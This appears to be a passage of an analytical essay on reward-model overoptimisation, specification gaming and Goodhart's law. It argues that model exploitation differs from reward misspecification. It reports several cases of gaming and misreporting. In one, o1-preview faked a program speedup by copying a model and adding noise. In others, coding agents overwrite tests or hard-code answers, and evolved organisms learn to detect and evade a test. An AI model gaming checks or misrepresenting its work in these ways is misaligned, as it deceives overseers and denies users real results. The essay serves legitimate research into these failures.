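| Reward model trained on dry-floor trips | 10 | 15 | Wet floor |
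| Raters with photographs | 10 | 11 | Wet floor |
| Intended value | 10 | 4 | Dry aisle |

For the wet floor, the model-to-label gap is 4 and the label-to-intent gap is 7. Enough ratings of wet-floor trips would lower the reward model's score from 15 to 11, but the robot would still take the wet floor and the designers would still lose 6. The raters would have to open the cartons to change the robot's choice.

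Gao and colleagues mention a real case in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball. More ratings from people who could not tell this from an actual grasp would have reinforced the same behavior.

Random disagreement among raters is common but less serious, because it averages out over enough labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that human raters typically agree in only 60 to 75 per cent of comparisons.

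An agent can therefore have a false belief about the ratings and also a wrong objective, because the ratings differ from what people want. The robot that maximises the designers' ratings can correct its beliefs about those ratings, but if the designers rate from photographs, it will knowingly choose broken goods that look intact. An agent has a reason to correct for the label-to-intent gap only if it treats the ratings as fallible evidence of what people want, and it then needs another source of information about how the raters err.

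### Optimising against a learned reward

Gao and colleagues measured how the model-to-label gap changes under optimisation. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which 90,000 were available to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model supplied both the labels and the final scores, there was no label-to-intent gap.

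They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the one the proxy scores highest becomes the output. They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy by its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they calculated this as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the divergence increased. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in gold score over the starting policy followed these curves:

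- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial benefit and β the growing harm, and both differ between the two methods. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it in an experiment up to n = 60,000.

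Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every size, while β fell as the reward model grew, so by the formula the gold score peaks higher and at a greater divergence. More data also raised the gold score and reduced the later decline, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Training once on four times as much data helped substantially, but training four times on the same data did not.

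Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not make the problem worse. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They compared only these two sizes, so their result does not establish a general trend. Pan and colleagues found several rewards for which larger networks did more harm.

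The optimiser's curse cannot explain the decline if the reward model's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, because the true value of the chosen response would then keep rising. Gao and colleagues blame the decline mainly on responses that differ from the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better from examples where this was true, then give high scores to answers that are far too long.

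Fresh labels should help with such errors, just as fresh data from the current policy helped world models. If developers divide the optimisation into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay constant and that the distances add up across stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

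### How much preference data can buy

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for the effect of data. They find that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and K is the divergence budget, which limits how far the policy may move from its starting point.

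Their theory treats optimisation as choosing among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of all responses suits any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than:

σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The square root of the logarithm appears because the expected best of n normal draws grows at about the rate √(log n), as in the optimiser's curse. The divergence limit is similar, since with a budget of K the policy can select the best of roughly e^K responses.

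Suppose p is 0.01 and developers have 300,000 comparisons. The data limit is then log(6,001), or about 8.7, and a larger divergence budget cannot raise the bound. Doubling the data would add about 0.7 to the limit. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the divergence budget in line with the logarithm of the data. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

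The proof that policies can come close to the bound uses an ideal reward model, which scores each response by its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Like the shrunken estimates in Smith and Winkler's remedy, these scores are correct on average even after selection. Optimising harder against them can stop helping but cannot lower the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed can therefore happen only when the reward model is not ideal. Calculating the ideal scores requires the right prior, which was the weak point of inverse reward design.

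Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They collected 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300 pairs per prompt, for up to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each and recorded the highest average gold reward across the optimisation strengths they tried.

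They then fitted curves of the form a + b × f(M) to the results for ten sizes of dataset. R² is the share of the variation that a curve explains. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n selection, the fits were:

| f(M) | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The √log M fit had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 with noiseless labels, across the three proxy sizes and two optimisation methods. When random noise changed about a third of the labels, R² was between 0.947 and 0.963. The evidence clearly favours logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is weaker on whether the exact form is log M or √log M. For the 0.6-billion proxy, log M fitted about as well as √log M, and slightly better with noisy labels. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

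When data are the limit, the law implies that large improvements require far more comparisons. Doubling √log M means multiplying log M by four, which raises the number of comparisons from M to M⁴. A developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about 4,300 for a gain 10 per cent larger, about 5.6 million for one 50 per cent larger, and a trillion for one twice as large.

These figures leave out the fraction p. If p is 0.01 and developers start with 5,000 comparisons, doubling the bound takes about 5 billion comparisons. That is a million times the original number, but far below the 625 trillion that M⁴ gives. Because the fitted curves also include the constant a, measured gains need not follow the fourth-power rule exactly.

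The law covers only the model-to-label gap, because the gold model again supplied both the labels and the final scores. Aouad and colleagues left tests with human preferences to future work, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

### What reward-model ensembles can remove

Developers can also train several reward models on the same labels and combine their scores, as others have done with transition models. This tests how much of the error differs between the models. Suppose each model's error is the sum of two independent parts, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's error has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, but adding more models can never reduce it below 1. The shared part still varies from response to response, so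 a search for high-scoring responses can exploit it.

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty proportional to the scores' variance. In the invented example below, the sound response is worth 3.5 and the two bad ones are worth 2. The penalty is half the variance, the setting that worked best in their tests of best-of-n sampling.

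| Response | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Bad, overrated mainly by one model | 9, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Bad, overrated by all | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The average ranks both bad responses above the sound one. The two cautious methods reject the response that one model greatly overrates, but no method rejects the one that all five overrate equally.

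Coste and colleagues replaced human raters with a reward model of 7 billion parameters and used proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. To imitate human disagreement, they also made a version of the data in which 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, the gold score did not decline with the two cautious methods, but it did with the average when the labels were noisy. All three methods still improved the final gold score over single reward models, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones.

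Coste and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning, the cautious methods alone reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for diverging from the starting policy eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent the decline, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found more errors that ensembles could not remove. They pretrained five language models (trained them from scratch on general text), varying only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each, again varying the seed. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But on the summarisation and helpfulness tasks, when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest score to different responses more than half the time.

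In *Helping or Herding?*, reward models scored one another's top choices higher when they shared a pretraining seed. So ensembles with different pretraining seeds worked better than ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed, though both did better than single models. Some errors were still common to every member of an ensemble. In one example, all the models gave a positive score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Assistants trained for helpfulness overused formulaic answers.

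Reward models may agree because they all learned the same accidental pattern from limited data, which more varied labels could correct. They may also agree because they correctly learned a mistake that the raters make, such as favouring long answers. Agreement alone does not distinguish these cases. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal part of the model-to-label gap, but it contains no information about the label-to-intent gap.

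The members of ensembles designed to save computation may share even more errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that attach several scoring layers to a single network, so every member uses the same underlying representation of the text. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes a method that reduces rewards when models or human annotators disagree. The method assumes that disagreement limits the average size of the reward error, which is false when all the models or annotators make the same mistake.

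### Reward models in 2026

Recent open-source reward models still make many such mistakes. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a similar but flawed one. For legal and compliance questions, two lawyers wrote or revised the good responses, and a language model then introduced one flaw into each, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat, keeping the length about the same. The table shows how often each reward model scored the good response higher on the 967 test pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

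| Reward model | Parameters | All test pairs | Worst of 13 types of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8 billion | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 74.2% | 21.4% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7 billion | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8 billion | 71.8% | 40.0% |
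| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 79.9% | 61.4% |

A model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 20 billion, so size alone does not explain the differences. Within the InternLM2 family, however, the larger model scored about 10 points higher, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that size helps.

The lowest score, 21.4 per cent, came from pairs in which the flawed response left out appropriate caveats. The reward model may have learned poorly from its labels, or the raters who provided them may have preferred confident answers. The benchmark compares the scores with expert judgement, so it cannot separate these two causes. It also uses fixed responses that were not optimised against these reward models, and an optimised policy might find worse errors.

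Liu and colleagues also repaired the models without retraining them. In each model, a scoring layer turns the network's internal representation of a response into a reward. They used examples in which the flawed response had scored higher to find the directions in this representation associated with the flaws, then made the scoring layer less sensitive to those directions. Across the eight models, this raised the share of correct choices on the targeted types of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points. Performance on the other types stayed about the same or improved in most models and fell by up to about 2 points in others. The repair requires examples of each flaw, so developers can use it only for flaws they already know about.

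### Predicting rewards inside a world model

Some agents learn both a transition model and a reward predictor, and plan with both. The predictor's errors are false beliefs about the reward the environment will give, but they are not always separate from errors in the transition model. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) shows that a flawed transition model can produce situations that could never occur, for which ordinary data cannot determine the reward.

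In the example, a spaceship in a simple video game shoots at targets. Each shot subtracts 1 point, a hit in the middle of a target adds 20, and any other hit adds 10. The transition model predicts each pixel from a small area around it. If that area is too small, the model cannot draw an explosion correctly and produces an image that never appears in the real game.

A handwritten reward function that looks for correct explosions gives this image no points for the hit. The function is perfectly accurate in the real game, but in the flawed model it makes shooting look worthless. Talvitie argues that the useful prediction is 20 points, because the distorted image represents a hit in the middle.

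Talvitie's solution is to run the same actions in the model and the real game, and train the reward predictor to match each imagined image with the reward received at that moment in the real game. In deterministic environments, when the simulated actions don't depend on the situation, the average error in predicted value over T steps is at most:

sum from t = 1 to T of γ^(t−1) × average |R(sₜ, aₜ) − R̂(zₜ, aₜ)|

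Here sₜ is the real situation at step t, zₜ is the imagined one, and R̂ is the reward predictor. The formula has no separate term for errors in the transitions, so it allows the imagined situations to be wrong as long as the predictor gives them the right rewards.

In the experiment with the flawed explosions, Talvitie trained the transition model on its own imagined situations to make its rollouts more stable. Planning still failed with the handwritten reward function and went poorly with a reward predictor trained only on real images. With a reward predictor trained on imagined images, the agent did about as well as one with a perfect model. The agent originally failed because it underestimated good plans, which is not model exploitation.

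The five-part division of the loss assumes that the stated reward R has a meaningful value in every situation the learned model can produce. Some of those situations are impossible, and the designers may never have had a preference about them. Talvitie's method instead uses the reward that the same actions earn in reality, so the agent can correct its reward predictor with evidence even when its transition model remains wrong.

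Reward predictors can also overestimate reward. In the single-author preprint *When the World Model Lies*, Khassanov (2026) reports this error in DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on imagined experience. On AntMaze, a task in which the agent almost never received a reward, its average imagined reward after 500,000 steps was 1.50, compared with 0.030 in its recorded experience. Its return in evaluation stayed below 0.05. In a version of the task with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05.

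This suggests that a shortage of reward data caused the problem, but the comparison does not show whether the agent imagined impossible situations or misjudged possible ones. The recorded average may also include experience from older policies, so the fiftyfold ratio does not directly measure how far the agent overrated its current policy. Khassanov proposes three remedies, including a penalty for disagreement among several reward predictors. He predicts that together they would reduce the gap about fourteenfold, but has yet to confirm this by experiment.

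## How do discussions of specification gaming and Goodhart's law confuse the two?

Discussions of specification gaming and Goodhart's law often confuse the two failures because they compare only an agent's score with what its designers wanted. This comparison doesn't show whether a plan scored too well because the world model predicted its results wrongly or because the stated reward gave those results the wrong value. Collections of specification gaming examples therefore include both failures under one name, and both can occur in each of the standard kinds of Goodhart's law.

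### Bugs in simulators

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, compiled the best-known collection of specification gaming examples, which mixes model exploitation with faults in the reward. It held around 60 examples when Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues described it in *Specification gaming* (2020). In many of them, the agent exploits a fault in a simulator. One simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. A copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, also includes Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball trick and an entry on planners that choose plans through the worst-modelled parts of the environment, both clear cases of model exploitation. The same list includes a boat that, because of a fault in its reward, circles to hit the same targets instead of finishing its race. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the post that introduced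 the list, calls the category "somewhat vague".

Krakovna and colleagues deliberately include the exploitation of simulator bugs in specification gaming because they count the training environment as part of the task specification. For them, a simulator with the wrong physics is a wrong specification. They argue that the underlying problem is a false assumption by the designers, and that designers can make such assumptions outside simulators too. For example, the designers of a traffic system might assume that the road network's software has no security holes.

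In the traffic example, though, only the designers have a false belief. A system that finds and uses a security hole has an accurate model of the network. The designers' mistake led them to write an objective that did not rule out using the hole. Most wrong objectives come from some false belief of the designers, so if we counted their beliefs, reward misspecification would hardly exist as a separate failure. To distinguish the two failures, we have to ask whether the model used to choose the plan was wrong.

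*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) comes closer to this division. It collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated creatures. In most of this work, a fitness function scores each candidate, and the algorithm copies the best ones with random changes. The paper separates "misspecified fitness functions" from "unintended debugging", in which evolution exploits a bug in software or hardware. But a bug amounts to a wrong belief about the world only if the buggy program was supposed to represent the world.

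The classification therefore depends on what the simulator is for. If it stands in for the real world, it serves as T̂, even if people wrote it by hand. A plan that works only because of a bug then has a high predicted value but a low realised value, and choosing it is model exploitation. If the simulated task is itself the target, as in a video game, the simulator is the real environment, T. The plan then achieves its score in the real environment, so any fault lies in the specification.

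| Case | What the agent exploited | What the designers cared about | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft braking | A force too large for the computer to store, which became zero | Real aircraft | Model exploitation |
| Robots in the video game NERO | An engine bug that let them wiggle up walls | The game | Flaw in the specification |
| Q*bert | A bug that kept the first level going while points piled up | The game | Flaw in the specification, or no failure |
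| Five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe | A move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory and forfeited | A contest between programs | Flaw in the specification |
| Riverraid | A bug that held the plane still at the start of the level | The game | Reward misspecification |

In 1997, Feldt was evolving software to control the cable that stops planes landing on an aircraft carrier. The score correctly rewarded low stress on the plane, the cable and the pilot. The evolved programs created forces so large that the simulator's number overflowed to zero, which earned a perfect score. On a real carrier, the same programs would apply those large forces.

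The Q*bert agent raised the game's record from around 24,000 points to nearly a million. This is a failure if the designers wanted the agent to play the levels. But Krakovna and colleagues point out that when researchers use Atari games to test learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins through a loophole. The NERO team did object to the wall-walking, and they fixed the game engine rather than the fitness function. Designers can do this when they control the environment, but a warehouse owner can't change how friction works.

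The Riverraid bug comes from experiments by Pan and colleagues, who rewarded agents for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, and treated the game score as the intended reward. Some agents halted the plane while the simulator's clock kept running. The plane survived in the environment where Pan and colleagues tested it, so no prediction was false. The reward was at fault because it counted survival without progress. The same reward did no harm when agents flew normally, so the flaw mattered only in combination with the bug. If researchers had used the game to design an autopilot for a real plane, halting in mid-air would have been model exploitation instead.

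### Cases that are hard to sort

William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms to score each arrangement. The search placed all the atoms at the same point, which the model scored as very low in energy. The failure was a false prediction if the objective was low energy in reality, and a wrong objective if the objective was the model's output. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as a misspecified fitness function, but the same function both predicted the energy and scored the arrangements.

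A learned reward model raises the same problem, but we can ask whether the agent would change its plan if it learned what the designers approve of. That question doesn't help with the carbon search, because the algorithm responded only to its fitness score and couldn't use other evidence. After the physicists patched their model, the search found an arrangement that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

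We don't know enough to classify some other cases. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent learned to make a key reappear. *Specification Gaming Examples* attributes this to a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the original console, but adds that it may be an intentional feature of the game. If it is a flaw, we would still need to know whether the researchers cared about the original game or the emulated one.

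An agent can also learn a model of a simulator, which is itself a model of the real world. In one entry, an agent with a learned world model had to make a simulated robot, the "half cheetah", run forward as fast as possible. The robot ended up spinning, and the simulator overflowed. The learned model may have predicted the simulator correctly, while the simulator misrepresented any real robot. If so, this was model exploitation when we compare the simulator with a real robot, but not when we compare the learned model with the simulator.

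### The four kinds of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe a regulator who has a goal G but can act only on a metric M. The regulator selects states of the world in which M meets some threshold, and the relationship between M and G then breaks down. For a planning agent, M corresponds to predicted value and G to intended value. Predicted value depends on both the learned model and the stated reward, so an error in either one can make M diverge from G. Manheim and Garrabrant classify cases by how the relationship breaks down, not by whether the error is in the model or the reward.

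**Regressional Goodhart** occurs when the metric M equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high M also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Either a false belief or a wrong objective can produce this effect. A coach who wants to win may overestimate tall players, and watching them play would correct that belief. Watching them would not change the choices of a scout whose employer pays by the centimetre, because the scout has the wrong objective. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* calls it apparently the easiest kind to beat, using Bayes' rule. Both can be true, because shrinking the estimates removes the average disappointment but does not recover everything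 lost by choosing on noisy information.

In **extremal** Goodhart, selection pushes the world into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant mention models that fit a simple polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data. Suppose a robot moving at speed v causes breakage of v + 0.1v³. At a speed of 1, the straight line v gives 1 and the true figure is 1.1, so the line looks adequate. At a speed of 10, the line gives 10 and the true figure is 110. If the line is part of the robot's world model, the robot has a false belief, and one fast trip will reveal the error. If the designers instead used the line as the reward's breakage penalty, the robot may correctly predict breakage of 110 and still receive a penalty of only 10.

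**Causal.** The regulator's action changes the relationship between the metric and the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a false belief, a regulator builds windmills using a model of wind speed but forgets that many windmills slow the wind. They also describe a teacher who raises test scores by altering them, which adds nothing to learning. The teacher may have no false beliefs, and if so is pursuing scores instead of learning.

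Manheim and Garrabrant say that causal effects require neither uncertainty nor an incorrect understanding, but later attribute them to mistaken or missing understanding, or to a lack of foresight. The first claim is true of the teacher who only wants higher scores, but a teacher who wanted pupils to learn, and understood that altering scores doesn't help, would have no reason to alter them. In their setup, the regulator acts on M even when G is the goal, which hides the difference between having the wrong objective and being wrong about how to achieve the right one.

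Gao and colleagues classify a reward model's bias towards long answers as causal Goodhart, because informative answers may be both longer and better, but padding an answer does not make it more informative. They expect this bias to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments, so one could not tell from the shape of a curve which kind had occurred.

**Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals causes the breakdown. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders understood the situation but did not share the authorities' goal, while the authorities wrongly predicted how people would respond to the reward. The difference in objectives is always necessary in this kind of case. A false belief is common but not necessary, since the authorities might have expected some fraud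 and accepted it.

The second party can also exploit a metric even when it isn't rewarded for doing so. Manheim and Garrabrant write the regulator's metric as G_R + X and the second party's as G_A × X, where G_R and G_A are their goals and X is a feature the regulator wrongly rewards. Suppose a company hires for skill plus polish, and a recruitment agency wants its friends to get the jobs. The agency puts forward polished friends and unpolished strangers in equal numbers. The list as a whole doesn't favour friends, but when the company picks the polished candidates, it hires only friends. This works because the agency knows how the company will select.

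Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments, because they thought the models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that their scaling laws might not hold for systems that could do so. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and notes that it is defined in terms of agents, while the other categories are defined in terms of statistics. Diagnosing an adversarial failure therefore means asking separately what each party believed and what each party wanted.

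### One name for several faults

Recent writing still groups these failures together. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and reward tampering among concepts synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent trained on a correct reward learns a goal that matches it only in the training situations, so rewriting the reward may not help. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the physical or digital mechanism that produces its reward.

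Their formal definition is narrower and matches the one used here. Reward misspecification occurs when the proxy reward does not preserve the true reward's ranking. Both rewards score the same output, so no world model is involved. But they also count "hallucinated justification" as a form of reward hacking. This is a fault in the reward only if the language model invented the justification because training rewarded it for sounding convincing. The model might instead simply be wrong about the facts.

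The same vocabulary appears in research on simulators and learned models, where *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* describes offline reinforcement learning as a "proxy-hacking" problem. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief for policymakers from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the boat race, the tic-tac-toe program and robots that wiggle up walls as examples of specification gaming. A reader might conclude that all three needed a better reward, although the robots needed a repaired game engine.

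### Objective mismatch

The term "objective mismatch" describes a source of false beliefs, though it sounds like another name for reward misspecification. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses it for the difference between how developers train a world model and how they use it. They train the model to give high probability to recorded outcomes one step ahead, then use it to choose actions that earn reward. The model's training objective can be poorly suited to choosing actions even when the reward is exactly right.

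Lambert and colleagues tested how closely a model's predictive accuracy correlates with the reward a planner earns using it. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of the half cheetah, and measured each model's accuracy by the log-likelihood of the data under that model. A correlation of 1 would mean that reward rose in a straight line with log-likelihood.

| Data used to measure accuracy | Correlation, cart and pole | Correlation, half cheetah |
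|---|---|---|
| Expert behaviour | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| The learning agent's own behaviour | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Samples from the whole range of situations | −0.06 | 0.19 |

The correlations are weak partly because a plan visits only some situations, so errors elsewhere may never matter.

Lambert and colleagues altered one of the cart-and-pole models to show that a model can become much less useful for planning without becoming less accurate. They adjusted only its last layer, about 1 per cent of its parameters, searching for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The planner's reward fell from 176 to 98 while the likelihood slightly improved. This proves that such models exist, but not that ordinary training often produces them. The lower reward is also not necessarily due to model exploitation, since a planner can do badly because the model underrates good plans.

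Their proposed remedy changes how the model learns and leaves the reward unchanged. They gave less weight to training examples further from an expert's path, which helped the cart-and-pole agent learn from small datasets. Restricting the data too closely to that path made performance worse, because the agent then had no reliable predictions when it strayed. The method also requires designers to know a good path in advance, and they often don't.

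### Cheating in training and cheating on a prompt

A forum post, *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, separates two other things that are both called reward hacking. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores highly under the reward function but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, without changing what the program does. After several failed attempts, o1-preview made the program copy the original model and add random noise to imitate fine-tuning.

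A flawed training reward and a model that cheats on tasks can each occur without the other. Training can reward flattery, or overuse of the word "genuinely", without teaching a model to cheat. Conversely, models have learned to cheat on coding tasks from documents about reward hacking, and even from training with perfectly accurate outcome labels. Cheating on a prompt therefore does not prove that the training reward was wrong. The post mentions a study that explains specification gaming with examples from training, then demonstrates it with models that cheat at chess, without examining how they were trained. The post does not fault the study, but notes that readers could easily take the result as a finding about the models' training objectives.

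This distinction concerns where the score comes from, so it cuts across the distinction between false beliefs and wrong objectives:

| Source of the score | False belief | Wrong objective |
|---|---|---|
| Reward during training | A controller trained in the learned Doom model relies on putting out fireballs | A traffic policy rewarded for average speed stops cars on the ramp |
| Task in the prompt | A coding agent expects its program to work generally, but it works only on the visible tests | A coding agent overwrites the tests, knowing that its program is broken |

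Misspecified-reward exploitation belongs in the upper right of the table, and task gaming mostly in the lower right. The two coding agents may get identical test results, which is why violation rates in coding studies depend on judging which of the agent's actions were deliberate. An agent might also hard-code the answers because it wrongly believes that the user only wants the tests to pass. One sentence from the user would correct that belief but would not stop an agent that cares only about passing the tests.

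The post argues that the remedies also differ. Better training environments address a faulty reward, but a model that cheats for other reasons might need training that makes it more willing to admit defeat. The post also expects task gaming to do more damage in safety research than in capabilities research, because measures of success in safety research are easier to game subtly. The two phenomena would be almost the same in a model that wanted training reward and understood how developers assign it, but the post's author knows of no observed case.

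### Motives, knowledge and mistakes

Two sets of terms in AI safety make distinctions similar to the one between false beliefs and wrong objectives. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, is aligned but mistaken. Better knowledge would improve the assistant without making it more aligned. Christiano considers many of the problems outside this definition less urgent and expects them to need quite different techniques.

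If each robot's stated reward represents what it is trying to do, and the designers want speed minus breakage, then the warehouse robot with the false model (case 1) would be aligned in this sense and the speed-only robot (case 2) would not. But Christiano warns against equating what a system is trying to do with the objective that training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction and people pursue other things. A wrong training reward is therefore not enough to establish what the trained system is trying to do.

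The definition also counts some errors as mistakes even though evidence cannot fix them. For example, a robot might try to satisfy its designers but have a prior that rules out the possibility that they care about breakage.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misalignment from mistakes, but it groups risks by the remedies they share. It says standard safety engineering, such as testing, should drastically reduce mistakes because they involve no adversary. It also says severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Its strategy for misalignment begins with good oversight of the system.

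Whether testing reveals a failure does not depend only on whether a belief or an objective is wrong. A trial on a wet floor would reveal the breakage in both case 1 and case 2, because neither robot behaves differently during tests. Model exploitation is also an unusual mistake, because a search for high scores selects the plans that the model overrates. More tests inside the same model would only repeat the error, so the tests have to take place in the real world.

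Organisms can evolve to defeat a test without intending to. Lehman and colleagues describe how Ofria tried to stop digital organisms from evolving faster replication. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that replicated faster than their parents. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stop replicating in response. When he made the inputs match the normal environment, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up replication, but only some of the time, so some passed the test and replicated faster afterwards. He finally succeeded by tracking replication rates in the normal environment. The organisms had no motives in Christiano's sense, but testing them posed the same problem as testing an adversary.

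### The objection that the harm is the same

The distinction may not matter to someone deciding whether to switch a system off or who should pay for the damage, since a broken load of goods costs the same whatever caused it. One could also argue that it matters little in general, because a single definition covers inversions from either source, and in cases such as the carbon search we can't tell which failure occurred.

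The distinction usually matters to somebody repairing the system. In the early 1990s, Karl Sims met both problems in one project while evolving simulated creatures. He scored creatures on land by their average speed over ten simulated seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before he started measuring. In the water, creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that errors built up in the simulated physics and drove them forward at impossible speeds, so he corrected the simulator. Neither repair would have solved the other problem, because falling over works under real physics, and a creature that has settled can still twitch.

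People also discover the two failures in different ways. A measurement of the real force on Feldt's braking cable would have contradicted the simulator's figure of zero, even if nobody suspected an overflow. When Krcah evolved creatures to jump, he first scored the height of a creature's centre of gravity, and some creatures evolved into motionless towers. He then scored how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and some scores improved nearly tenfold. These scores were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. Krcah discovered only by watching the creatures that they were tall poles that tipped over and swung their feet into the air.

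Some precautions, such as shorter searches and checks on real outcomes, help with both failures. In the carbon search, which name we use for the failure makes no practical difference, because correcting the energy model corrects both the prediction and the objective.
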